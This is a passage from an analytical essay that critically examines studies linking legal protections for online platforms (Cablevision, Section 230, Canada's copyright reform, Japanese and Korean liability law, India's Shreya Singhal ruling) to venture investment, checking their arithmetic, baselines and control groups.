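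Germany is an even clearer case, because its cloud companies raised nothing in the ten quarters before the first ruling or in the ten quarters after it. The share elsewhere in the EU rose by 1.15 points, so the estimated effect of the German rulings is −1.15 points. Any European country without a cloud industry would produce this result, whether or not its courts had ruled on remote recording. The calculation cannot show whether the rulings deterred investors or there was nothing to invest in.

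The rulings may have stopped a French or German industry from forming, which would appear in the data only as an absence of investment. Evidence that they did would have to come from other sources, such as founders who abandoned plans or funds that turned down deals on legal advice.

The dollar version of the French regression gives an estimated loss of $9.9 million in cloud investment a quarter. The 25 other EU countries in the comparison together attracted $9.8 million a quarter over the same two years. If the estimate is right, France alone would have attracted about as much as all of them combined if Wizzgo had won.

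The French and German estimates have also changed between versions. Lerner's separate 2012 study put the losses at $4.6 million a quarter in France and $2.8 million in Germany, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Study Finds EU Copyright Law Harms Investment In Cloud Computing* (2012). Borek, Christensen and colleagues (2013), including Lerner and Rafert, repeated those figures in an earlier paper also called *Lost in the Clouds*. By 2015 the estimated loss had fallen by more than half for France and by four-fifths for Germany, while the American estimates stayed the same.

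### Funding and later use

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) commissioned the original 2011 study to find out whether investors had put more money into American companies after the ruling. Its members at the time included Google and Microsoft, as Intellectual Property Watch's *Less Copyright Liability Found To Boost Cloud Computing Investment* (2011) reported, and both companies sold cloud services. The 2013 version acknowledged funding from CCIA, Harvard Business School and a research network in Toulouse. The 2015 paper uses the same 243 companies and the same American totals.

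CCIA's funding may have influenced which question Lerner and Rafert asked. CCIA wanted to know about investment in technology companies, and the study measures only that. The funding doesn't make the numbers wrong, and Lerner and Rafert published enough detail for readers to examine them.

Harvard Business School lists the 2015 version as a working paper. It does not seem to have appeared in a journal, and nobody seems to have published a replication or formal critique. The figures still entered political debate. Techdirt's *Study Shows How SOPA/PIPA Will Harm Investment In Key Innovations* (2011) used the first study to argue against two anti-piracy bills then before Congress. Three years later, SCOTUSblog, a website about the Supreme Court, published an article saying that between $0.7 billion and $1.3 billion in "additional" venture capital had followed the Cablevision ruling. Readers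 would naturally take this for an observed increase, but it was not one.

The 2011 and 2013 versions also equated the venture money with $2 billion to $5 billion of ordinary corporate research. This conversion relies on earlier work by Samuel Kortum and Lerner, who estimated that a dollar of venture capital produced three to four times as many patents as a dollar of corporate research. They based that estimate on data from American manufacturing, with venture capital's share measured from 1983 to 1992, so applying the ratio to software start-ups in 2009 is questionable.

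### Aereo and the content owners

The Supreme Court narrowed the Cablevision precedent in June 2014. Aereo gave each viewer a separate coin-sized aerial and a separate copy of each programme, so that it could describe every transmission as private. The lower courts agreed, relying on Cablevision. *The Aereo dilemma and copyright in the cloud* (Horten, 2014) explains that the Supreme Court focused on what the service did rather than how it was engineered. Because Aereo resembled a cable company, the Court held that it performed the programmes publicly and needed permission. By then Aereo had raised nearly $100 million, according to *Did The Supreme Court just murder Aereo?* (Primack, 2014). Presumably the Cablevision ruling attracted some of that investment and the Supreme Court's decision then wiped it out.

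The justices did not overrule Cablevision, and they left remote storage and cloud computing for a later case. CMS Law-Now's *Aereo* (2014), a law firm's commentary, judged that the cloud industry had avoided serious harm. CCIA's blog, Project DISCO, cited the estimate of $728 million to $1.3 billion and predicted that the decision would deter investment in new services. If a favourable ruling raised cloud funding by two-thirds, an unfavourable one should have reduced it at least somewhat after June 2014, especially for companies that store video. A researcher could test the original finding by using the same equation to look for that effect.

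The Aereo ruling also gives an idea of the effects on content owners, which the investment figures omit. *Law on the Market?* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues 2015) measured how share prices responded to fifteen years of Supreme Court decisions. In the two days after the Aereo ruling, shares in the broadcaster Sinclair rose 15.4% relative to the market, CBS 5.9% and Fox 4.6%, adding about $4.4 billion to the three companies' combined value. These gains should not be subtracted from the cloud estimate, because Aereo threatened the fees that broadcasters collect for live television and Cablevision's recorder did not. But they show that a copyright ruling can affect content owners by much larger sums than start-ups.

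Lerner and Rafert acknowledge that they cannot assess the effect on social welfare, because they observe neither investment by large corporations nor the long-run effect on the production of creative work. The Cablevision ruling transferred a right from studios to technology companies, so funding for technology companies could rise even if the studios lost more than the start-ups gained.

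## Funding of internet platforms under Section 230 and the E-Commerce Directive

Masnick tried to study Section 230 as Lerner had studied the Cablevision ruling, but he had no single event to examine. Section 230 applied to the whole United States at once, and courts worked out its meaning over the next two years, just as internet investment was starting to grow rapidly. So he compared American platforms with European ones, and American companies that rely on Section 230 with those that rely on copyright rules. He also looked at a few countries before and after a change in the law.

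Masnick concluded that Section 230 had probably doubled or tripled venture investment in American internet platforms. He also wrote that American platforms were five times as likely as European ones to raise more than $10 million, and nearly ten times as likely to raise more than $100 million. NetChoice, which co-published the paper, has internet companies as members, and they benefit from Section 230. That is a reason to check the arithmetic, and the paper includes enough numbers to do so.

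He misreports Lerner's study, on which he modeled his own. He gives its estimate of the added investment in cloud computing as $2 billion to $5 billion, but that figure was for the equivalent amount of corporate research, not for venture capital.

### Dividing by two

Section 230 is an immunity, while Europe's hosting rule is a safe harbour, like the American rule for copyright. Masnick reasoned that if stronger protection attracts investment, platforms should raise more money in the United States than in Europe, and the gap should be wider than it is for other companies.

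He took the platform figures from a chart in a European Commission report of 2009 on social networks, blogs, video sites and similar services. Reading from the chart, he put American venture investment in such companies at 4 to 6 times the European level between 2005 and 2007. But American venture capital was larger in general. He estimated that general lead at 2, from data on venture funds in 1999 and 2000, and divided:

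effect of Section 230 = (US platform funding ÷ EU platform funding) ÷ (US venture capital ÷ EU venture capital)

This gives 4 ÷ 2 = 2 at the low end and 6 ÷ 2 = 3 at the high end. The calculation is a form of difference-in-differences that uses ratios instead of subtraction. It assumes that with identical laws, the American lead in platform funding would have equalled the American lead in venture capital as a whole. The result is therefore sensitive to the estimate of that overall lead, which is the divisor.

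| General US lead over the EU | Implied effect of Section 230 on platform funding |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.7 to 4 times |
| 2 (Masnick) | 2 to 3 times |
| 3 | 1.3 to 2 times |
| 4 | 1 to 1.5 times |
| 5 | 0.8 to 1.2 times |
| 7 | 0.6 to 0.9 times |

An effect of 1 means the law made no difference. Dividing by 4 leaves no effect at the low end of the range, and dividing by 6 leaves none at the high end either.

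Masnick calls 2 a conservative choice, partly because the American lead was smaller before 1999. He also points out that Section 230 was already in force by 1999, so a baseline from that year may include some of the law's effect, and dividing by it would remove too much. This point is fair but limited, because the baseline covers all venture capital, including fields such as biotechnology that don't involve hosting users' posts.

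The bigger problem is that the baseline is five to eight years older than the platform figures. Bottazzi and Da Rin (2002) compared the two venture industries during the 1990s and found a large and growing gap between them. If the gap kept growing, a baseline of 2 was too low by 2005.

Two sets of figures suggest that it was much too low. The first, from the Commission report itself, shows that in 2006 American companies of the relevant kind raised more than €500 million and European ones less than €150 million. The Commission's researchers judged this gap comparable to the one in information technology generally, and wrote that Europe lagged no further behind in these services than in other sectors. If they were right, the two ratios in the formula are about equal and the effect is close to 1.

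The other set comes from Lerner and Rafert, whose cloud data imply that before the Cablevision ruling IT companies of all kinds raised about $4.1 billion a quarter in the United States and $0.6 billion in the EU, a ratio of nearly 7. The European total is rough because it comes from an average of very uneven quarterly shares. Dividing by 7 would also imply that Section 230 reduced platform investment, which is hard to believe. Still, dividing by anything near 7 eliminates the doubling or tripling.

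The numerator is also unreliable. The Commission's researchers took the American and European data from different sources and warned that the two might not be comparable. They estimated the American figures through 2005 from a chart on a technology blog, and Masnick then read his 2005 ratio off the researchers' own chart.

### "5 times as likely"

Masnick used Datafox, a commercial database, for the claims about large funding rounds. He counted companies founded between 2000 and 2014 that Datafox classified as social media, e-commerce or cloud computing.

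| | United States | Europe | Ratio of counts | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All companies | 27,538 | 12,381 | 2.2 | |
| Raised over $10 million | 2,680 (9.7%) | 466 (3.8%) | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| Raised over $100 million | 410 (1.5%) | 47 (0.4%) | 8.7 | 3.9 |

The published "5 times" and "nearly 10 times" match the ratios of the number of American companies to the number of European companies that raised over $10 million and over $100 million. Masnick describes these ratios as likelihoods, although he notes that Europe had roughly half as many companies overall. Because the United States had more than twice as many companies, an American company was only 2.6 times as likely as a European one to raise over $10 million and 3.9 times as likely to raise over $100 million.

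These gaps are still large, and chance does not explain them. Even for the rarer event, which has only 47 European cases, the 95% range for the ratio is about 2.9 to 5.3.

The raw counts can still be defended if Section 230 encouraged people to found more companies, because dividing by the number of companies would then remove part of its effect. The right claim would then be that the United States produced 5.8 times as many well-funded companies as Europe, but that ratio needs to be adjusted for the larger American venture industry. Masnick made such an adjustment for the chart but not here. With his divisor of 2, the ratios of counts fall to 2.9 and 4.4.

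Most of the difference in rates arises early in a company's life. Of the companies that had passed $10 million, 15% in America and 10% in Europe went on to pass $100 million, a ratio of only 1.5. This pattern is consistent with the risk of lawsuits keeping investors away from small companies, but a shortage of early funding in Europe would also produce it.

The categories are also too broad for the purpose. A shop that sells its own shoes online is an e-commerce company, but it needs little protection from liability for what its users post. A European company that moves its head office to California to be near investors would presumably count as American.

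Masnick also examined a narrower group of "platform" companies, using Crunchbase and another database, Owler. He found 3,889 in the United States with total funding of $9.8 billion and 1,759 in the EU with $1.2 billion, or about $2.5 million and $0.7 million per company. These totals are hard to reconcile with the Datafox figures. The 410 American companies that each raised over $100 million must together have raised at least $41 billion, more than four times Masnick's total for all American platforms. Either the platform group leaves out most of the big companies in the Datafox group, or its funding records are incomplete.

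He also compares 2017 revenue, which was $138.3 billion for the American platforms and $4.2 billion for the European ones. The gap probably reflects a few companies that won users worldwide, including in Europe, where they operated under European liability rules.

### Music streaming

Masnick's cleverest check could, in principle, separate the effect of Section 230 from the effects of other differences between America and Europe. Section 230 does not cover copyright, and the two regions had similar copyright rules for hosts until the EU changed its rules in 2019. So if Section 230 explains the American lead, the lead should be smaller in businesses where copyright is the main legal risk.

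Between 2000 and 2014, European music streaming companies raised $900 million in 34 rounds, while American ones raised just over $300 million in 46 rounds. Masnick, summarising the paper on his website Techdirt, wrote that weaker protection in the United States had driven "investment dollars elsewhere".

By Masnick's own baseline, American companies generally raise twice as much as European ones, so with similar laws, American streaming companies should have raised about twice as much too. They raised a third as much. Something other than the difference between Section 230 and the European rule therefore changed the ratio by a factor of six, which is more than the whole effect Masnick attributes to Section 230. The most likely cause is Spotify, which with Deezer received the largest investments in Europe. If one or two companies can change a sector's total this much, the total is weak evidence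 about the law's effect in either direction.

Streaming is also a poor test of host liability, because many of these services choose and pay for their recordings and do not depend on users' uploads. Pandora told the American copyright royalty judges that until September 2016 it had operated exclusively as a non-interactive service under the statutory licence. This licence lets an internet radio service play recordings without negotiating with every record company, as long as it follows the rules and pays a set royalty. The government sets that royalty through the Copyright Royalty Board (Strickler, 2025, *Identifying an "Effectively Competitive" Market*). For such a company, the price of music matters far more than the procedure for takedown notices. SoundCloud and Dailymotion, which Masnick also lists among the European successes, do host uploads and would be a better test, but he gives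 no separate funding figures for them.

A similar check using the Commission report, which lists 99 leading sites by type and location, points the other way. Among social networks, where the main legal risk is what people say about each other, 18 were American and 9 were from the EU. Among sites for sharing video, photographs and music, where copyright is a much bigger risk, 17 were American and only 1 was from the EU. On Masnick's reasoning, the American lead should have been wider among the social networks. These numbers are small, and they count sites, not money. The American networks were also much bigger than the European ones. Still, the counts show how easily the comparison changes with the choice of industry.

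### Exit rates in the United States

Comparing industries within the United States avoids the differences between continents. For this comparison, Masnick began with testimony by David Pakman, a partner at the venture firm Venrock. Pakman had counted about 175 digital music companies backed by venture investors since 1997. Only seven, or 4%, had returned more than $25 million in profit to investors, and at least 15 had gone bankrupt or been sold in distress. He put the share of profitable outcomes at 28% for companies that provide software over the internet, 27% in mobile communications and 23% in e-commerce.

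Pakman gave these figures in testimony filed for the radio company iHeartMedia in a royalty dispute. He complained that music companies could not make money under American copyright law. He may well be right, but a company failing because songs cost too much is not evidence about the effects of liability for what users do.

Masnick then repeated the exercise with Crunchbase.

| Industry | Venture-funded companies | Successful exits | Shut down |
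|---|---|---|---|
| Digital music | 158 | 7.6% | 8.2% |
| Social media | 5,554 | just under 28% | 10% |
| Cloud computing | 1,928 | nearly 40% | 4% |
| Cloud storage | 192 | about 30% | 5% |
| E-commerce | 8,175 | just over 30% | 6% |

Masnick seems to have measured the 7.6% and the 28% differently, so the gap between them may be less decisive than it looks. In digital music he found 43 exits, 7 companies that had gone public and 36 that other companies had bought. He reviewed each one, excluded those that had sold for too little or did not really belong, and kept 12, which is 7.6% of 158. He does not say that he screened the exits in other industries, and for e-commerce alone that would have meant judging about 2,450 of them.

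If he counted every sale and flotation in the other industries, the matching figure for music is 43 exits, or 27% of the 158 venture-funded companies, nearly the same as in social media. The 43 may include some companies without venture funding, however, and they make up only 15% of the 293 names on his full list. The true gap could therefore be anywhere from about one to thirteen percentage points, compared with the twenty he reports.

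The shutdown rates have a similar problem, but this time it weakens his argument. Masnick writes that companies relying on Section 230 shut down less often, yet his figure for social media is higher than the 8.2% he gives for music. The music figure matches 24 closures among all 293 music companies. If all 24 had venture funding, the rate among the 158 venture-funded companies was 15%, which is higher than the social media rate. He adds that many of the music companies still listed as operating had websites that no longer worked.

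The 12 successful music exits include Spotify, Last.fm and Shazam, which Masnick elsewhere counts as European, so the test in his American comparison did not hold the country constant. Without these three, the rate would be even lower, about 6%.

Masnick wrongly groups cloud storage with the businesses that rely on Section 230. Its customers store files, some of which are copyrighted films and songs, which is why Lerner expected a copyright ruling to matter to the industry. If cloud storage belongs with the copyright businesses, then one of them had a 30% success rate, and copyright rules alone cannot explain the poor results in music.

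A music company needs licences from a handful of record companies, any one of which can ruin it by refusing. Social networks and online shops do not face that problem. They also serve much larger markets, which is probably one reason investors backed thousands of them but fewer than two hundred music companies. A fairer test would compare businesses that attract different kinds of lawsuits but have similar costs and customers, such as a site for written reviews and a site for users' photographs.

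### Other reasons for the American lead

By 2002, venture capital had been growing in the United States for three decades, with much less growth in Europe, according to Bottazzi and Da Rin. The gap therefore opened long before internet forums could be sued. Pension funds supplied much of the American money after 1979, when the Department of Labor made clear that they could invest part of their assets in venture funds. European investors also had less experience. Popov and Roosenboom (2013) cite research showing that European venture capitalists supervised their companies less actively than Americans did, especially in the early 1990s, and became more involved later. European venture capitalists still consider fewer opportunities, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Risk capital*.

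Investors need a way to sell their shares, and in the United States young technology companies could list on Nasdaq, while European stock markets had traditionally been unwelcoming to companies without a track record, as VoxEU notes. Several European countries opened special markets for such companies in the 1990s. Germany's Neuer Markt closed in 2003 after the crash, two years before Masnick's chart begins.

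Language and borders probably mattered more to social networks than to most businesses, because people join the network their friends use. Europeans used these services almost as much as Americans did, but they were divided by language and country. Skyrock had about 70% of the visitors to social networking sites in France. Xing, a German network for professionals, had to launch its site in 16 languages, while an American network could reach some 300 million people in one.

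In *R&D and the Financing of Ideas in Europe*, Masnick's source for the baseline, Bottazzi (2004) asked why Europe turned so little of its research into successful new companies. Her recommendations include stronger competition policy, a European patent, friendlier taxes, less red tape, better bankruptcy rules and easier finance for new ventures, but none concerns liability for users' content. She wrote before most social networks existed, so the omission proves little about them. Still, her recommendations suggest that Europe had many other obstacles that applied to technology companies of every kind.

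Many people date the start of the dot-com boom to Netscape's flotation in August 1995, six months before Section 230. Amazon and eBay also started before the law passed. In Europe, the deadline for adopting the E-Commerce Directive came after the boom had ended. Masnick attributes Europe's smaller industry partly to this late protection. That may be right, but American companies would have had a lead of several years anyway.

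Section 230 protects a forum in Ohio as fully as one in San Francisco, yet American platforms clustered around San Francisco Bay. California accounted for nearly half of American corporate research in software and computer services. The law cannot explain why one part of the country did so much better than the rest, and whatever does explain it would also have given the United States an advantage over Europe.

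Section 230 may still have had an effect. The rival explanations are about as poorly measured as the law is, and nobody has shown how much of the gap each accounts for. But the rival explanations together could easily account for a lead of four to six times, since the lead in IT generally seems to have been about that large.

### The defenders' case

The best argument for Masnick's conclusion is that these causes may work together. He found little sign of an effect in Argentina, which had few start-ups and venture funds, and he suggests that legal protection matters mainly where an industry already exists. Silicon Valley had engineers and money, and Section 230 let companies there build services that a European lawyer might have advised against. If that is right, the other advantages of the United States are not evidence against the law's effect, because the law made them more productive.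 A country without those advantages should then expect much less from copying Section 230.

The defenders also offer a plausible mechanism, which is the cost of lawsuits to small companies. Inserra adds that large companies can afford the lawyers, so wider liability would protect them from new competitors. This is mostly a prediction about which companies receive investment. A rule could shift investment from start-ups to established platforms without changing the total much, and Masnick's comparisons of total funding would not show that shift.

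The evidence mostly points in one direction, and Masnick stresses that he found the same pattern in many places. This repetition is less persuasive than it would be if the comparisons had different weaknesses, because nearly all of the transatlantic ones share a confounder, the larger American venture industry.

Masnick remarked in 2019 that people credited Section 230 with creating a trillion dollars in value, but there had been "little formal attempt" to collect economic evidence. The law is unusually hard to study because it took effect nationwide at once, so no American state can serve as a comparison group, and because venture data from before 1996 contain hardly any platforms.

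Disagreements between courts might help researchers study how liability affects funding. Inserra describes two cases about the design of apps. In 2019 the Second Circuit ruled that Section 230 protected the dating app Grindr, after a man's former boyfriend used false profiles to send more than 1,400 strangers to the man's home and workplace. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit allowed a negligent design claim against Snapchat over a filter that displayed the user's speed, which a driver had used before a fatal crash. The facts differ, since Snapchat made the filter itself. But a researcher could test whether funding for similar apps changed after 2021 in the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers, relative to New York. As with the Cablevision ruling, the test would be weaker because companies can be sued far from their head offices.

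### From the caveats to the headline

Masnick cautions that American and European venture investing have always differed, that other factors are probably at work, and that his comparison of platform companies is "not a perfect comparison". He hoped the paper would lead to more research, and he said on Techdirt that he did not mean it to be the definitive look at the subject. He is more confident in his summary, where he writes that the evidence "strongly suggests" the five-fold and ten-fold differences, and in his conclusion, where he calls the evidence for a strong positive effect "significant and compelling".

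Others cite these figures with fewer caveats. In February 2026, thirty years after Congress passed Section 230, Inserra cited Masnick's finding that 28% of social media start-ups succeeded, compared with just under 8% of those in digital music. He attributed the lower rate to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's weaker protection and concluded that Section 230 "was, and remains, essential" for innovation and competition online. He used this to argue against proposals to narrow or repeal the law, and he wants a similarly protective framework for generative AI.

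Inserra does not mention royalties or say that Masnick cut the count of successful music exits from 43 to 12 by hand. A legislator who reads the two percentages side by side would reasonably think they were two measurements of the same thing.

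## Investment before and after legal changes in Canada, Japan, India, Argentina and Russia

Comparing a country with itself before and after a legal change avoids the main problem with the transatlantic figures. Masnick made four such comparisons, for India, Canada, Russia and Argentina. He asked a small panel of law professors which cases had mattered most to intermediary law, chose from their answers, and compared investment before and after each one, mostly using Crunchbase data. Choosing events for their legal importance is sensible because it makes it harder to pick laws that happened to precede a boom. But he does not reproduce the professors' list, so readers cannot tell whether he examined other countries and left them out.

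None of the four comparisons has a control group, and venture investment was growing in most of the world at the time. According to *Business Dynamics and Investment*, from NCSES, the U.S. government's science statistics agency, the worldwide total rose from $71 billion in 2013 to $694 billion in 2021, then fell by about half in two years. Investment probably rose after any law passed in the mid-2010s, whatever its subject.

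### Canada's copyright reform

Canada's Copyright Modernization Act, which limited hosts' copyright liability and created a notice-and-notice system, became law on 29 June 2012. Masnick dates the change to November 2012 and compares the number of funding rounds for start-ups that host or create content in the three years before and after. The number nearly doubled. Among content platforms, he sees a "new floor" of around 100 rounds, up from a few dozen. He calls this strong evidence that clearer protection drove investment.

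Most of the Act, including the exemption for hosts, came into force in November 2012, according to the law firm BLG (2014). The government held back the notice-and-notice provisions while it considered whether they needed detailed regulations. It asked for views in late 2013, received nearly 60 responses, and decided not to make any regulations. Canada Gazette's *Order Fixing the Day that is Six Months after the Day* (2014), published on 2 July 2014, brought the provisions into force on 2 January 2015. By then, about 26 of the 36 months in Masnick's "after" period had passed.

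Notice and notice therefore cannot have caused most of the rise, although Masnick cites it as one of the reform's advantages for platforms, but the exemption for hosts still could have. Notice and notice by itself only adds work, because intermediaries must forward complaints and keep records for at least six months in case the copyright owner sues (Government of Canada, 2014). Smaller internet providers had told the government that they would struggle with the cost. Canadian hosts had the exemption without this duty for 26 months, so if the law was driving investment, one would expect the fastest growth in that period. Masnick's three-year window averages that period with the later one, when the duty applied. The duty was also a smaller change than it looks, since according to the Canada Gazette it formalised a voluntary system that some copyright owners and internet providers already used.

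The rise in funding also began slightly before November 2012. Masnick suggests that investors reacted when the Act passed in June. But if a venture deal takes six to twelve months to arrange, as Lerner and Rafert wrote in defence of their own study, most rounds that closed that autumn were under way before the Act passed. Investors may instead have reacted while Parliament was debating the bill. In that case the law could still have contributed to the rise, but some of its effect would fall in the "before" period.

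Masnick names four companies that grew after the reform. Hootsuite raised about $225 million of its $300 million after the law changed, Kik about $200 million of $220 million, Wattpad about $100 million of $120 million, and ScribbleLive about $45 million of $50 million. Together, they raised about 83% of their funding after the change. But all four had raised money before it, and start-ups that survive usually raise bigger rounds as they grow. One could pick four successful American companies of the same age and find much the same pattern with no change in the law.

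The reform covered only copyright. Copyright matters a good deal to Wattpad, where users post stories, but it is less obviously the main legal risk for Kik, a messaging app, or Hootsuite, which sells a tool for managing accounts on other companies' networks. A Canadian forum sued for libel had the same legal protection in 2013 as in 2011. Any effect the reform had on investment is therefore little evidence of the value of an immunity like Section 230.

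### Canada with a control group

Investment elsewhere in the same years provides a check. The National Science Board's *Global venture capital investment, by financing stage and selected region* (2018) gives annual totals from the commercial database PitchBook, and its calendar years nearly match Masnick's two periods. Seed funding, in the last column, is early investment that pays for a first version of a product.

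| | All venture capital, 2010–12 | All venture capital, 2013–15 | Change | Change in seed funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | $3.5bn | $4.7bn | +34% | +127% |
| United States | $110.7bn | $181.5bn | +64% | +158% |
| European Union | $20.2bn | $35.1bn | +74% | +120% |
| World | $161.6bn | $300.4bn | +86% | +168% |

If Canadian investment had grown as fast as the world's, it would have reached $6.6 billion, but it fell $1.9 billion short. With the United States as the control group, the shortfall is $1.1 billion. The Canadian dollar lost about a fifth of its value against the American dollar over these years, which lowers the Canadian growth rate but explains only part of the gap with world growth.

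The table does not show that the reform drove investors away. It adds up dollars for companies of every kind, while Masnick counted rounds at content companies, and a small sector can boom while the total lags. Seed funding is probably more comparable to a count of rounds, because a few very large deals do not dominate it. Canadian seed funding more than doubled, much as it did in Europe, but grew less than in the United States, and neither of those places had passed a similar law in 2012. A near-doubling in the number of Canadian rounds is roughly what one would expect from the worldwide boom in small deals.

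Other evidence is more favourable to Canada. Signal49 Research's *Venture Capital* ranks 16 rich countries by venture investment as a share of GDP, and Canada rose from third-worst in 2009 to second-best in 2014, partly because most of the others had not recovered from earlier falls. That period includes three years before the reform, so the ranking does not show whether the improvement began before or after it. The National Science Board also shows Canadian investment rising by 88% in 2016, to $3.2 billion, while the world total fell by 3%. This may have been a delayed response to the regime, which had by then come fully into force. But KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q4 2018* (2019), which also uses PitchBook data, reported that Canada reached $2.9 billion for the first time in 2018. The two reports cannot both be right if they use the same definition, so the 2016 figure is weak evidence.

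A better test would compare Canadian content hosts with other Canadian software companies, or with American content hosts. Crunchbase has data on all of them, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

### Japan: no estimate of investment

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how Japan's liability laws affected investment before or after 2001. Masnick's paper has no Japanese case, and CCIA and the Copia Institute did not include Japan in their later study of platform rules in seven countries. The National Science Board's table counts Japanese start-ups with those in the rest of the world.

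Japan has a detailed legal history, most of it told in English by the law professor Anupam Chander. *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (Chander 2014) starts with the usual explanations for the region's success: Stanford and Berkeley, nearby venture capital, and workers who can move freely between employers. Chander accepts that these help explain why Silicon Valley did better than other parts of the United States, but thinks they do not explain why its companies also outperformed those in the rest of the world.

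He argues that American courts, Congress and the executive branch deliberately reduced the legal risks of internet businesses in the 1990s, in what he calls a "cobbled industrial policy". Europe, Japan and South Korea also adapted their laws, but they held intermediaries more responsible for users' conduct, allowed fewer exceptions to copyright and protected privacy more strictly. He asks readers to imagine a venture firm in about 2005 considering a start-up with millions of users and no profits. If a court could hold the start-up responsible for the photos and videos its users share, a $100 million investment might go to plaintiffs and lawyers.

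Chander argues that an injunction alone could force a company to redesign its service in a way that made it uneconomic. This is his reply to the objection that damages are usually much lower outside the United States. In the investor's calculation, the danger is more a lower chance of success, p, than a large judgment, L. The argument is reasonable and would apply even to a company that never paid damages.

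### Forums, search engines and Winny

Japanese courts held forums responsible for libel before Japan had a statute on the subject. In 1997 a Tokyo court found the internet provider Nifty Service liable for posts in a forum called "Contemporary Ideas". The forum's manager had left them up, apparently hoping to steer the quarrel back to the issues. An appeals court reversed the decision in 2001, the year the Diet passed the Provider Liability Limitation Act. Chander calls the Act a "pale shadow" of Section 230, partly because of its vague "reasonable grounds" test.

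In 2002, a court applied such a standard to the bulletin board 2Channel, which had refused to remove users' attacks on a veterinary clinic in a thread entitled "Corrupt Animal Hospital". The court awarded 4 million yen, or about $40,000, using the approach of the new Act although the events came before it took effect. Many more lawsuits followed, and judgments against the founder, Hiroyuki Nishimura, eventually ran to millions of dollars. In 2009 he sold the site, which then had about 500 million page views a month, to a Singaporean company. Chander thinks the legal risk may have made it hard to raise the money to expand abroad, which is plausible, but he has no evidence that any investor turned Nishimura down.

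American courts can excuse a new kind of copying as fair use, but Japanese copyright law listed the permitted exceptions, and the list did not include search engines, which have to copy web pages to index them. The Diet added an exception for search engines in 2009, which took effect in 2010. Until then, according to a Google employee whom Chander quotes, Google and Yahoo kept their search servers outside Japan. The same amendment made it legal for sellers to show small pictures of artworks in online auctions.

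The prosecution of Isamu Kaneko was more alarming for programmers. Kaneko, a researcher at the University of Tokyo, began distributing a file-sharing program called Winny in 2002. Police arrested him in May 2004 for continuing to distribute it while knowing that some people used it to infringe copyright. He resigned from the university. In December 2006 a Kyoto court convicted him and fined him 1.5 million yen, even though the judge accepted that he had not specifically intended to cause infringement. The Supreme Court finally cleared him in December 2011. The 2001 Act did not protect him because it limits a provider's liability for damages, and he faced a criminal charge.

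File-sharing services also faced liability in the United States, where, as Chander acknowledges, the Supreme Court's 2005 ruling in *Grokster* ended two of them. But that was a civil case, and the Court applied its rule only to companies that encouraged infringement. Kaneko was convicted of a crime for releasing a program, and limited liability does not protect a programmer from prison.

The closest evidence we have to a measurement of the law's effect in Japan is how people responded. After the Winny conviction, a researcher who taught programming told his students to release their software overseas. Nishimura was already paying a company in Palo Alto $20,000 a month to host 2Channel, and the search companies had their servers abroad. These are signs of a chilling effect, or at least of an industry moving some of its operations abroad. They also suggest that moving was fairly easy, since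 Nishimura would have paid part of that amount to a Japanese host anyway, and Japanese users could still search the web. However, foreign hosting did not protect him from Japanese lawsuits.

The search reform would be the best starting point for a proper study because it has a clear date and affected one kind of business. A researcher could compare funding for Japanese search companies with funding for other Japanese internet companies before and after 2010. Even a well-designed study might find no effect, since Google and Yahoo were well established by then. Such a study also could not show what would have happened if start-ups had been able to rely on the exception in 1998.

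### South Korea and the limits of Chander's comparison

South Korea is Chander's other main Asian example. In 2009 its Supreme Court held four web portals, Naver, Daum, SK Communications and Yahoo Korea, liable for defamatory posts about a man named Kim. The court ruled that a portal had to remove clearly defamatory material it knew about, or had reason to know about, even if the victim had not complained. The awards were between 5 million and 10 million won, a few thousand dollars each, but the portals hosted many posts.

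Copyright law was strict as well. Soribada, a music-sharing service, installed a filter that blocked any song whose owner had asked for protection. The Seoul High Court still ruled against it in 2007, suggesting that Soribada could have allowed only songs that the owners had licensed. Services usually have to remove what owners object to, but under this approach they must get permission for everything first. In 2009 the government also gained the power to close the accounts of repeat infringers and, after warnings, whole websites.

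Yet Naver and Daum became established businesses under these rules, as did the social networks Cyworld in South Korea and Mixi in Japan. Chander raises this objection himself and replies that the presence of American companies can protect local ones, because an official who attacked a practice common to both would also be taking on Facebook and Google. This may be true of later years, but it does not explain how the companies got started, since Cyworld launched in 1999, before Facebook existed, and Mixi launched in the same month as Facebook. He adds that strict laws probably made it harder for the local companies to raise money and offer new features, but he gives no investment data to support this.

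The comparison also includes only one success, the United States. Its other advantages, such as a large single market and an older venture capital industry, would fit the pattern as well as its law does. Chander's account combines defamation, copyright and privacy law, so even if law was decisive, we would not know which area of law was responsible.

Chander warns that a rule that works in one country may fail in another, and that law may have no effect without other conditions. In a later article he calls law a "complementary explanation" for American dominance, which seems about right. He also thanks Google for research awards that supported the work. The work is valuable as legal history because it documents risks that a founder faced in Tokyo but not in California, though it cannot show how many companies those risks prevented.

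### India after *Shreya Singhal*

In March 2015 India's Supreme Court struck down Section 66A of the Information Technology Act, which had made it a crime to send "grossly offensive" messages online. In the same case, *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*, it read another section to mean that an intermediary has to remove material only after an official body has decided that it is unlawful, not just because a private person complains. India added new duties for platforms in 2021, but for several years its hosts had much stronger protection than European ones.

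Masnick found 1,642 investments in Indian start-ups in the three years before the ruling and 3,938 in the three years after it. Their value rose from $15.4 billion to $46.9 billion. These are his most striking before-and-after figures, but they cover start-ups of all kinds, including many that host no content.

The boom in Indian venture investment began before the 2015 ruling. According to the National Science Board, investment more than tripled in 2014, from $1.5 billion to $5.1 billion, and 85% of that year's money went to later-stage companies. The World Economic Forum (2015) reported that India's share of global venture capital doubled to 6% in 2014. Investment rose again to $8.2 billion in 2015, then fell by 57% in 2016, the first full year after the ruling. This left it almost a third below its 2014 level, so comparing only 2014 and 2016 would suggest that stronger protection had reduced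 investment.

World investment is a rough control for Masnick's longer periods. It roughly doubled, from $222 billion in 2012–14 to $440 billion in 2015–17, based on the National Science Board's figures combined with KPMG's total for 2017. If Indian investment had grown at the same rate, it would have risen from $15.4 billion to about $30.6 billion. It actually rose by $31.5 billion, so the worldwide boom would account for nearly half of the increase, leaving $16.3 billion to explain.

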